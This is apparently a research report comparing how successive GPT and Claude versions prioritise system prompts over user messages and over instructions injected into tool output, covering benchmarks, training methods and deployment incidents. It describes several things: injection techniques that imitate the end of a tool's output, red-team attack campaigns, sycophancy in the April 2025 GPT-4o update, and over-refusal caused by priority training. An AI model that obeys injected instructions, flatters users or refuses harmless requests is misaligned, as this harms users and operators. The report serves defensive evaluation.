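The main tests of system messages include no comparable pair of results for GPT-4o. In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o with its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, but did not date the GPT-4o version they used. They wrote 500 system messages, each followed by five user instructions, and 549 of those 2,500 instructions conflicted with the system message. A reply passed only if it satisfied every relevant rule.

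| Model | User agrees with system message | User conflicts with it | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 76.6% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o (undated) | 77.8% | 71.4% | 76.4% |

The overall scores are nearly equal because four fifths of the instructions contained no conflict. On the instructions with a conflict, GPT-4o scored five points lower. With 549 conflicts, this difference is just under two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

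A related experiment in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested only one dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The model followed all the instructions in a test 84.3% of the time when they were at the start of the user's message, and 78.1% of the time when they were in the system message. Nothing in these tests contradicted the instructions, so a conflict does not explain the difference.

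### How IH-Benchmark scores a version

McCauley and colleagues' IH-Benchmark, published in July 2026, covers newer models and distinguishes between the kinds of rules an operator might write. It includes 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, along with 299 controls. It also includes 1,824 scenarios in which an instruction hidden in a tool's output conflicts with the user's task, along with 66 controls.

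The researchers sorted the scenarios into families, each testing one type of rule, such as a ban on a particular word. They then grouped the families into categories, six for each of the two kinds of conflict. If category $k$ has $F_k$ families, and a version passes $p_{kf}$ of the $n_{kf}$ scenarios in family $f$, its score for that kind of conflict is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1}{F_k}\sum_{f=1}^{F_k}\frac{p_{kf}}{n_{kf}}$$

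The published figure averages $S$ over five runs. The weighting keeps a large family from dominating the score, but it gives some scenarios more influence than others. A scenario about protecting customer data counts for 1/180 of the system-user score, while one about a tool's permitted settings counts for 1/420.

Short programs grade most scenarios, and 1,103 of the 2,688 also need a language model as a judge. The judge agreed with people on all 300 answers they labelled. Every Claude and GPT version compared below passed at least 97% of the controls, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain any of their scores. Refusal also explains few of the passes on tool conflicts, since the model fully or substantially completed the user's task in about 96% of a sample of 10,000.

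### Successive Claude versions

The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which each Claude version followed the higher-priority instruction. All rows except the last cover conflicts between the system prompt and a user.

| Type of rule | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format | 87.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 81.5 |
| Topics and stance | 94.2 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
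| Accuracy and completeness | 96.8 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.5 |
| Disclosure | 88.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 88.3 | 97.0 |
| Which tools to use | 80.6 | 81.6 | 99.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| How to use a tool | 94.6 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 96.6 |
| **Average, system against user** | 90.2 | 93.1 | 97.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| **Average, user against tool** | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 99.2 |

Each version of Opus was better than the last at following the system prompt when users' instructions conflicted with it, but how much an operator benefits depends on what its prompt contains. About three of the 4.4 points gained between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came from better compliance with rules on which tools the model may use. An operator whose assistant has no tools would not benefit from those three points. The two versions scored the same on rules about format.

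Opus 4.5 and 4.6 resisted every instruction injected into tool output in all five runs, but Opus 4.7 failed about 3% of the time. When the system prompt contained no warning about tool output, Opus 4.7 resisted 99.1% of instructions that simply followed the legitimate text, but only 91.3% when the injected text imitated the end of the tool's output, summarised the real content and asked the model to pause its task. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised the second figure to 96.7%. Opus 4.7 was therefore more likely than Opus 4.6 to follow the operator's rules when users contradicted them, but slightly more likely to let instructions in tool output override the user's task.

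Sonnet's average score against users rose by 1.6 points from 4.5 to 4.6, but its score on format rules fell by 7.3. An operator with a rule such as "reply only in English" might therefore see more failures after upgrading, despite the higher average. The bank's rule against football questions belongs to the topics category, where the score hardly changed.

Sonnet 4.6's format score fell only when the challenge came from a user. When the challenge came from a tool, the score rose from 86.6 to 97.6. The fall may also be limited to one family of prompts, because the category averages six families and a 44-point drop in one would be enough to produce it.

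### Successive GPT versions

The GPT models compared are GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The newer models can reason before answering, and the operator sets how much they reason. The final column shows results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

| Type of rule | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, medium effort | GPT-5.4, medium effort | GPT-5.4, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format | 79.9 | 96.3 | 97.9 | 92.8 |
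| Topics and stance | 96.7 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 75.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Disclosure | 95.7 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 94.2 |
| Which tools to use | 68.8 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 87.9 |
| How to use a tool | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| **Average, system against user** | 85.7 | 90.8 | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| **Average, user against tool** | 61.7 | 89.3 | 97.2 | 81.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored five points higher than GPT-4o on average, but lower on two kinds of rules that would matter to a bank. It scored 17 points lower on disclosure rules, which forbid the model to reveal sensitive customer data or copy out a tool's raw output. It scored seven points lower on topic and stance rules, where the failure rate roughly tripled, from 3.3% for GPT-4o to 10.3% for GPT-5.2.

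Both weaknesses also appeared when GPT-5.2 ran at low effort, where it scored 80.8 on disclosure and 92.7 on topics. They had largely gone by GPT-5.4. A bank would have had a more talkative assistant while it used GPT-5.2, but could have largely avoided the problem by moving straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

The disclosure loss didn't extend to tools, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both resisted 99.6% of injected instructions to leak information. A test of prompt injection alone, like those in most of OpenAI's 2026 system cards, would have shown no loss.

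### Reasoning effort

GPT-4o answers without a separate reasoning stage, so GPT-5.4 with reasoning off is the fairer comparison. It still scored eight points higher than GPT-4o against users and almost 20 points higher against tools. The newer model's advantage therefore does not come only from reasoning.

In GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to medium effort raised the score for following the system prompt by 4.3 points when it conflicted with user instructions and by 16 points when it conflicted with instructions in tool outputs. Low effort was enough for the full gain in user conflicts, with a score of 98.5, but reached only 94.2 in tool conflicts. Reasoning had the largest effect on injected instructions to change the format of an answer. The model resisted these 43.3% of the time without reasoning and 87.6% at medium effort. Compliance with topic rules barely depended on effort, so a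 bank that turns reasoning off to save money risks little on off-topic questions, such as those about football, and much more on text from outside sources.

The choice of reasoning effort can reverse the result of a comparison between versions. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5.2 at resisting tools. But an operator who moved from GPT-5.2 at medium effort to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off would have seen the score fall from 89.3 to 81.2. Default effort has changed between versions, so this could happen to an operator who never touched the setting.

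### Firmer wording

In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether tests like Chen and colleagues' measure something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt. McCauley and colleagues give an idea of how much the prompt matters. They compared their three wordings of the system prompt on 99 system-user scenarios in which the user openly asks for something forbidden. The wordings were the plain rule, the firmer one that rules out overrides, and the strictest, which scripts a refusal that the model must give to pass.

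| Version | Plain rule | Firmer rule | Firmer rule and scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 93.6 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 85.2 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 98.8 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4 | 98.8 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
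| **Mean of all 32 configurations** | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

The firmer wording added 14.9 points on average, more than most upgrades in either line. It also made the versions' scores more similar, as GPT-5.2 led GPT-4o by five points with plain rules but had no lead with firmer ones. An operator with a strongly worded prompt may therefore notice little change after an upgrade, even if the upgrade affects plainly worded prompts much more.

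In the tests with a scripted refusal, a model fails if it keeps the rule but declines in its own words. Neither the low score for Opus 4.5 in that column nor the 12-point gain in Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence of a change in how often the models broke rules. The gain may reflect closer adherence to the script. On plain rules, Opus 4.6 gained only 1.5 points. When users asked indirectly for something that a plain rule forbade, Opus 4.5 scored 84.6, Opus 4.6 scored 84.1 and Opus 4.7 scored 96.2.

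Versions also differ in how much a warning about tool output helps them resist injected instructions. GPT-4o resisted 59.5% of these instructions with no warning, 59.2% with a brief one and 66.3% with a detailed one. For GPT-5.2 at medium effort, the corresponding figures were 81.4%, 90.8% and 95.7%. An operator who found such warnings nearly useless with GPT-4o would have good reason to try them again after upgrading.

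### How far to trust a fall in one category

McCauley and colleagues report how much each score varied over five runs. This measures the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed set of tests, but not how much the score would change with a different set of tests of the same kind, which can matter far more.

The disclosure scores illustrate the difference. The standard deviation over five runs was 1.7 points for GPT-4o and 3.3 for GPT-5.2. The standard error of the difference between their averages is therefore

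$$\sqrt{\frac{1.7^2}{5} + \frac{3.3^2}{5}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

and a fall of 17 points is about ten times that. GPT-5.2 undoubtedly did worse on these particular scenarios. But there are only 35 of them. Treating them as a random sample of all the disclosure tests one might write gives a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.957 \times 0.043}{35} + \frac{0.787 \times 0.213}{35}} \approx 0.077$$

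or 7.7 points, and the fall is then only 2.2 standard errors. The same calculation for Sonnet's format rules, with 114 scenarios, puts the 7.3-point fall at about 1.5 standard errors. These estimates are rough and probably cautious, since they ignore the fact that both versions took the same tests, which a paired significance test would use. On the other hand, anyone who looks through six categories for several upgrades will find some falls by chance. The loss on disclosure is a good reason for an operator to test its own disclosure rules, while the loss on format is a weaker one.

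Another limit is that the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 can't be tied to particular snapshots, because the researchers used the undated names gpt-4o and gpt-5.2. Someone who repeats the test may get a different snapshot. This problem doesn't affect GPT-5.4, for which they used a dated name, or the Claude models, whose names refer to fixed versions. McCauley and colleagues also can't rule out that some of the forbidden actions, particularly those involving tools, overlap with behaviour that developers target in safety training. A higher score could then come partly from a general tendency to avoid such actions rather than from giving the operator's prompt higher priority.

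Each scenario has only one user message, so these scores don't measure whether a newer version keeps a rule better late in a long conversation. The most recent versions in the benchmark are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but by November 2026 operators were choosing among Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models.

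## How further training raises or lowers the weight of system prompts

A model learns from training to rank system messages above user messages, so the ranking can be strong in one model and weak or even reversed in another.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a data format or in plain prose. When given only one instruction from a pair, every model complied at least 94% of the time. When the system message contained one and the user message the other, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%. The researchers also tested the models with both instructions in the user message. Compared with that arrangement, moving one instruction to the system message made some models less likely to follow it. Google's Gemma-4-31B followed the moved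 instruction 45 percentage points more often, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 percentage points less often.

Telling a model in the prompt which instructions take priority is an unreliable substitute for training. In tests for *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, doing so brought no noticeable improvement. It can help newer models that reason before answering. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, found that a short reminder raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on IHEval's conflicts from 71% to 91%. The same reminder raised the score of the smaller and older Qwen3-8B only from 35% to 46%, and did not help Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

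### How IH-Challenge trains priority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of training models to rank instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if conflicting ones were absent, or refuse if that was impossible. The model resisted attacks up to 63% better than a copy trained similarly without these examples, and up to 34% better on kinds of attack left out of training. It also refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke such refusals.

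IH-Challenge, the 2026 training set by Guo and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is then updated to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three dangers: the tasks may be too hard, the model may learn to refuse everything, and the judge that scores the answers may make mistakes.

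Before training, a language model drafts the tasks. Each has a high-ranking instruction, a short program that checks answers, and a blank for the lower-ranking message. The instruction might be to reply with the last city mentioned, in a fixed format. The model also writes sample answers that should pass and others that should fail, and the researchers discard any task whose program fails to separate the two. Because the program checks only the high-ranking instruction, it remains valid whatever lower-ranking message fills the blank.

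During training, a second model fills the blank with a conflicting message. It drafts a message, tries it on the current state of the model in training, and revises it based on whether the answer passed, up to a fixed number of attempts. This attacking model never changes, but its messages become harder because the model it tests them on is improving. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and the model is updated. The researchers mixed in some ordinary work, such as writing and using tools, to protect the model's other skills.

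One of the four families of tasks uses harmless requests that look forbidden to penalize needless refusal. When the researchers left this family out of training, the average score on conflicts rose from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A bank that tested both models only on conflict prompts would therefore have preferred the one that refused more of its customers' harmless requests.

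### GPT-5-Mini before and after

The researchers applied this training to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. OpenAI describes GPT-5-Mini-R as an internal model, so comparing it with GPT-5-Mini shows how a round of training can change a model but doesn't measure the effect of any public update.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user message | 0.84 | 0.95 |
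| Developer message against user message | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Harmless requests, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests, outside test | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

After training, the model's failure rate in conflicts between an operator, such as the bank, and a user fell from 17 in 100 to 5 in 100. The test conversations came from people who had tried to break earlier OpenAI models. They differ from the training tasks, so the model had learned more than how to pass the checking programs. The score for conflicts between OpenAI's instructions and the operator's didn't change, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why.

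The gain also held against persistent human attackers. The researchers paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with a bonus for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original.

Training also changed which workarounds were worthwhile. Repeating the high-ranking instruction after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly weakened its other abilities. For GPT-5-Mini-R, workarounds of this kind helped less and weakened other abilities more, and some made the model less robust. An operator who added such a repetition for an older version might do better to remove it after an upgrade.

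The last two rows of the table show the drawbacks of the training. OpenAI lists them on its web page under the heading "No capability regressions", but the paper reports slight regressions. The win rate comes from comparing answers with o1's on a private set of questions typical of ChatGPT use, and the preference score measures style in a way designed to reflect what users like. Neither source gives the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the five-point fall in the win rate would be about 2.4 standard errors, but with 200 it would be only about one.

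The model sided with operators more often, but everyday questions rarely set a user against an operator, so a change in style is at least as likely to be why users liked it less. *InstructReplay* (2026) shows how such a change can happen. Three models fine-tuned on factual answers of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) became terse in general, although they had previously written about 340 tokens in reply to ordinary instructions. Their scores on tests that required a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while their scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge stayed within three points. Many IH-Challenge tasks also reward short or rigidly formatted answers, though Guo and colleagues didn't test whether this made users like the model less.

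### Whether rewarding user preference lowers priority

Training a model for user preference might lower the priority it gives to system prompts. The loss of user preference after training with IH-Challenge suggests this but doesn't establish it, since the loss could be a side effect of how IH-Challenge works. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. The study used small open models and a set of system prompts paired with user requests, half of which conflicted with the prompt. A larger language model gave every answer two scores from 0 to 1. One measured how well the answer obeyed the system prompt, ignoring the user's request, and the other how well it fulfilled the user's request, ignoring the system prompt.

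The researchers then trained some copies of each model on one score alone, and used their own method, HIPO, to train other copies on both scores. The table gives the system-prompt score on conflicting requests.

| Model | Original | User score only | System score only | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
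| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Rewarding only the user's satisfaction lowered obedience to the system prompt by 7 to 13 points in all four models, while the user score roughly doubled or more. The effect is real, at least in small models under this kind of reward, but the reward was extreme. A judge that ignores the system prompt gives a high score to an assistant that breaks the bank's rule by naming the winner of the match. People who rate a chat without seeing the operator's instructions might do the same, but people who know the rule might not.

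Obedience also fell on requests that were compatible with the system prompt, by 6.5 points on average, compared with 9.5 points on conflicting ones. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with conflict, because these models became less likely to follow the system prompt in general. The three-point difference could be chance, since there were only about 100 test prompts of each kind.

HIPO treats the system prompt as a constraint instead of a competing goal. If $J_{\text{user}}$ and $J_{\text{sys}}$ are the average user and system scores, training aims to

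$$\text{maximise } J_{\text{user}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}} \geq 0.7$$

In practice, each answer earns its user score plus $\lambda$ times its system score, after rescaling, and the weight $\lambda$ changes at every step $t$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_t - \eta\,(\bar{r}_{\text{sys}} - 0.7)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{r}_{\text{sys}}$ is the average system score of the latest answers and $\eta$ is the step size. Training rewards obedience to the system prompt more when the average is below 0.7, and gives relatively more weight to the user's satisfaction when it is above. On conflicting requests, Qwen3-4B's system score rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and its user score from 0.32 to 0.64. Both scores can therefore improve together from a weak starting point, although training on the system score alone produced more obedience to the system prompt.

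It is still an inference that preference training reduces the priority of system prompts in the GPT and Claude models, because none of these experiments trained a commercial model on real users' preferences and then measured how it handled conflicts between users and operators.

Preference training can also make a model give more weight to the system prompt. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation, a common method that shows a model two answers and teaches it to favour one. They always marked the answer that obeyed the system message as the better one, and two open models became much better at resisting conflicting instructions. The effect depends on which answer the developer marks as better, and an operator can't learn that from a release note that mentions only preference training.

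### What the training examples cover

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues noticed that existing training sets, including IH-Challenge, contained conflicts over how to do a task and conflicts between a task and a restriction, but none in which two messages set entirely different tasks. They generated 9,544 examples of this missing kind. In one, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's text inside tags, while the user asks the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system message.

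They measured the effect with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{performance with a conflict}}{\text{performance on the matching test without one}}$$

Training on the new examples alone raised $R$ by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, averaged over four benchmarks of more realistic tasks. Adding them to part of an existing NVIDIA training set raised $R$ by 18.0 and 10.5 points more, respectively, than training on that part alone. In a small fraction of cases, $R$ exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers see this as a sign of excessive defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts.

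Zheng and colleagues measured how much training improves when it includes user requests that conflict with the system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,200 examples, half of them with a user request rewritten to create such a conflict. The model's score on IHEval's conflict cases rose from 46% to 63%. Training on the same number of examples without conflicts raised it to only 54%. With random rewards, the score fell from 46% to 41%.

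Two versions could therefore go through the same kind of training and still differ because one was trained on more varied conflicts. This might help explain uneven results such as those of GPT-5.2, which beat GPT-4o on average but did worse on disclosure rules. OpenAI hasn't published what either model was trained on, so this explanation can't be checked.

### Side effects of training for something else

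Most updates aim to improve something other than instruction following, such as knowledge or mathematics, but they can still disturb how a model handles instructions. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on new information. Scores on a standard test of instruction following, which models learn in the later stages of training, fell by about 8 to 15 points, while abilities from the first stage hardly changed. The more a skill had gained in the later stages, the more it lost, with a correlation of about 0.9. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of research on updating models, describes the same risk for deployed models that developers repeatedly revise.

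These tests measured how well models follow instructions in general, not which instruction they follow when two conflict. Models also learn priority in the later stages of training, so further training probably weakens it too, but this is an inference. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old kinds of examples into the new training data, as Guo and colleagues did in the other direction.

Training can also instil a habit that overrides a request. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems learned to put its final answer in a box. When researchers asked for a different format, the model supplied it less often than before the training in four of five runs, and more often in the fifth. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so a developer who repeats the same training can't be sure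 whether it will make the model more or less likely to follow such a request. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) also found that training for mathematical reasoning often made models worse at keeping to users' constraints.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, and two open models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individual choice over the interests of the group, in questions about everyday decisions. When the prompt told the models to decide by the opposite value, they followed that instruction less and less as training went on, even on topics that the training hadn't covered.

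No user contradicted an operator in these tests. But an operator's prompt could meet the same obstacle if it asks for something the developer has trained the new version to avoid. For example, a bank may want its assistant to present both sides of a choice between saving and investing. If the new version has learned to favour one, the prompt may have less effect even if no customer objects to it.

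### Where priority fails inside a model

An adherence rate counts failures without explaining them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the process into three stages, each of which can fail. If the bank's assistant names the winner of the match, it may have overlooked the banking rule (a failure of identification), considered the rule but wrongly decided that the customer's wish came first (a failure of resolution), or decided to decline and then answered anyway (a failure of realisation).

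To tell these apart, the researchers examined the reasoning a model writes before its answer and used a language model to label each failure by the first stage that went wrong. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it does not record everything the model computes. The researchers also placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request.

Failures generally became more common as the two instructions moved further apart, and the type of failure also changed. On formatting and wording rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly at resolution when the instructions were close together, and increasingly at identification as the distance grew. Gemma-4-31B-IT also shifted towards identification failures, though it failed less often overall. On tests of protecting secrets and access, Qwen failed mainly at resolution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly at realisation.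 In one realisation failure, a model's reasoning correctly included the rule that the reply must not contain a secret code, but the reply contained it.

A model that fails to follow a rule during a task can still identify the conflict when asked about it. In a separate test, Gemma's system prompt required English and the user asked for French. When one exchange separated the two instructions, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and when eight did, it never kept to English. Yet when the researchers asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered correctly almost every time.

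Failing to mention a conflict is even weaker evidence that a model missed it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models on pairs of conflicting instructions with equal authority. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. If a bank's assistant gives the football result without mentioning the rule, the bank can't tell from the reply whether the assistant had registered it.

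Measurements of activity inside models support the same conclusion. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) found a signal of which side the model would obey in its early layers, the first steps of its computation. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar signal in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that usually obeyed the user. From its internal activity just before it answered, they could predict which side it would obey with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the conflict alone. They acknowledge that accurate prediction is unsurprising, because any model that sometimes obeys one side and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere.

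In one experiment, adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one layer of a model, without retraining, raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. The model was already capable of obeying the system prompt more often, and a fairly small internal change was enough to make it do so. An update might make such a change deliberately or by accident, although the experiment covers only one model and simple rules about format and wording.

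An update could in principle affect every stage of following instructions. Kariyappa and Suh suggest training each stage separately: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which prevails, and carrying out the decision. Conflict examples such as those in IH-Challenge bear most directly on deciding which instruction prevails, but its programs check only the final answer, so a better score can come from improvement at any stage. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training mainly damaged recognition, and their models often could no longer tell which answer matched the instruction. Further training on that question alone restored much of the lost obedience. Rewarding user satisfaction could plausibly make a model more likely to decide conflicts in the customer's favour, but Chen, Luo and colleagues didn't separate the stages.

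Kariyappa and Suh tested a single version of each model, so their results can't show which stage changed between versions such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The stage matters because, if the bank's assistant forgets its rule forty messages into a chat, an update that only improves how the model resolves conflicts it has noticed will raise the published score without fixing the bank's problem.

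## Reported incidents and silent changes in deployed services

Operators never see the training behind an update, so when an assistant starts behaving differently, they often have to work out for themselves whether the developer changed the model, the software around it or a hidden prompt. For each of the main cases from 2023 to 2026, the table shows whether there is good evidence that the service changed, that the model itself changed, and that the model began to give system prompts a different priority.

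| Case | Service changed? | Model changed? | Priority changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, from snapshot 0301 to 0613, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | Users disagree |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 under its own name, 2023 | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 under its own name, October 2023 | Almost certainly | Unproven | Unproven |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No published test |
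| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Users disagree |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Yes | No, according to Anthropic | No published test |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Yes | No, according to Anthropic | No published test |

### Complaints about GPT-3.5 in 2023

OpenAI had promised that gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 would follow system messages more reliably, but one programmer reported the reverse in a forum thread, *Gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 answers question beyond restriction*. The programmer wrote that a system message could confine 0301 to one subject area, while 0613 easily strayed and answered any question. This is the same failure as the bank's assistant talking about football, and of that year's complaints it comes closest to describing a loss of priority. The programmer reported no prompts, counts or repeated runs.

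Other users had the opposite experience. In *Major Issues in new GPT 3.5*, some said that 0613 failed to follow even basic instructions, while another said that it "actually listens to the system prompt". One found that it broke a required output format more often, and another that it never did. They used it for different tasks, including translation into French, an adventure game and searches for product codes. One participant suggested that 0613 might give the system message more weight, so that prompts written for the old snapshot no longer suited it. That could explain some of the disagreement, because a careless system message does more harm when the model gives it more weight.

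Complaints that 0613 later changed without a new version name have weaker support. *Gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 became useless* reported that an application had suddenly begun to ignore the results of its own function calls, and later that it was working again. Another programmer suspected a bug in the application. In *OpenAI has decided to go after and break gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 stable version*, a user claimed that 0613 had got worse overnight and now treated system input as if a user had typed it. The user had chosen 0301 for a classification task because OpenAI was not supposed to change it, but said that it now failed at the task too. The evidence was a single task, without repeated runs.

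Measurements, as well as users' impressions, suggest that 0301 changed in October 2023. *GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 showing different behavior suddenly* describes a team that had been predicting exactly how many tokens OpenAI would count in each request. On the afternoon of Friday 13 October, its predictions stopped matching OpenAI's counts. The average length of replies to one of its prompts changed at the same time. Another user's evaluation suite ran fine on 13 October and then began to fail.

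A further user measured the difference with tiny requests. On 0301, one system message containing only the letter "x" used 14 tokens, and 50 system messages used 357. If each request has a fixed cost $f$ and each message costs $m$, then

$$f + m = 14, \qquad f + 50m = 357, \qquad \text{so } m = 7 \text{ and } f = 7.$$

The same calculation for 0613 gives $m = 5$ and $f = 3$. The letter and the role name take up one token each, which leaves five hidden tokens per message on 0301. The user believed there had previously been four.

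OpenAI's servers had probably begun to wrap messages differently before passing them to the model. Identical messages still produced different token counts under the names 0301 and 0613, so several users were probably wrong to suspect that OpenAI was secretly serving 0613 under the name 0301. A change of wrapper could affect priority even if the weights stayed the same, because the wrapper marks where each message starts and which role it belongs to. Users did complain that 0301 followed instructions less closely, but they also complained of longer answers and more refusals, so the fault may have affected the model's behaviour in general.

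OpenAI publicly denied such changes. In June 2023 Logan Kilpatrick, then at OpenAI, said that models in the API, the interface that operators' software uses to call them, were static and did not change without notice. Willison (2023) pointed out that this assurance didn't mention ChatGPT. In November, a reply in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023) also said that the API models were static and called any change "a bug". The complaints and the assurances could both be true, since a bug in the software around a model would alter its behaviour even if its weights were fixed.

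OpenAI's policy has stayed much the same. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, said in June 2025 that it never silently changed its API models, though he called chatgpt-4o-latest "an explicit exception" (Willison, 2025).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newly trained version under the same name. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it did not announce the update proactively because it expected the update to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. By its count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

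The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When Chen, Luo and colleagues rewarded small open models only for satisfying users, the models obeyed system prompts less. The April update is the closest public parallel to that experiment because it used real users' approval to train a commercial model.

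Nobody has published the rate of adherence to system prompts before and after the update. OpenAI says it has extensive evaluations of the instruction hierarchy and that its offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. It doesn't say whether the offline evaluations included the hierarchy tests, which would probably have revealed a large loss of priority. Sycophancy is poor evidence of lost priority, because a bank's assistant could praise a customer's taste in football and still follow the bank's instruction not to say who won the match.

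Outsiders could easily have misjudged the cause of ChatGPT's flattery from the way OpenAI repaired it. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) published leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and an OpenAI employee had at first blamed the system message for the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase was not the cause and that the edit was a stopgap. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's answers on Saturday, Monday morning and Wednesday would have seen the effects of a prompt change and then a model change, both under the same model name.

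### A dated Gemini name that moved

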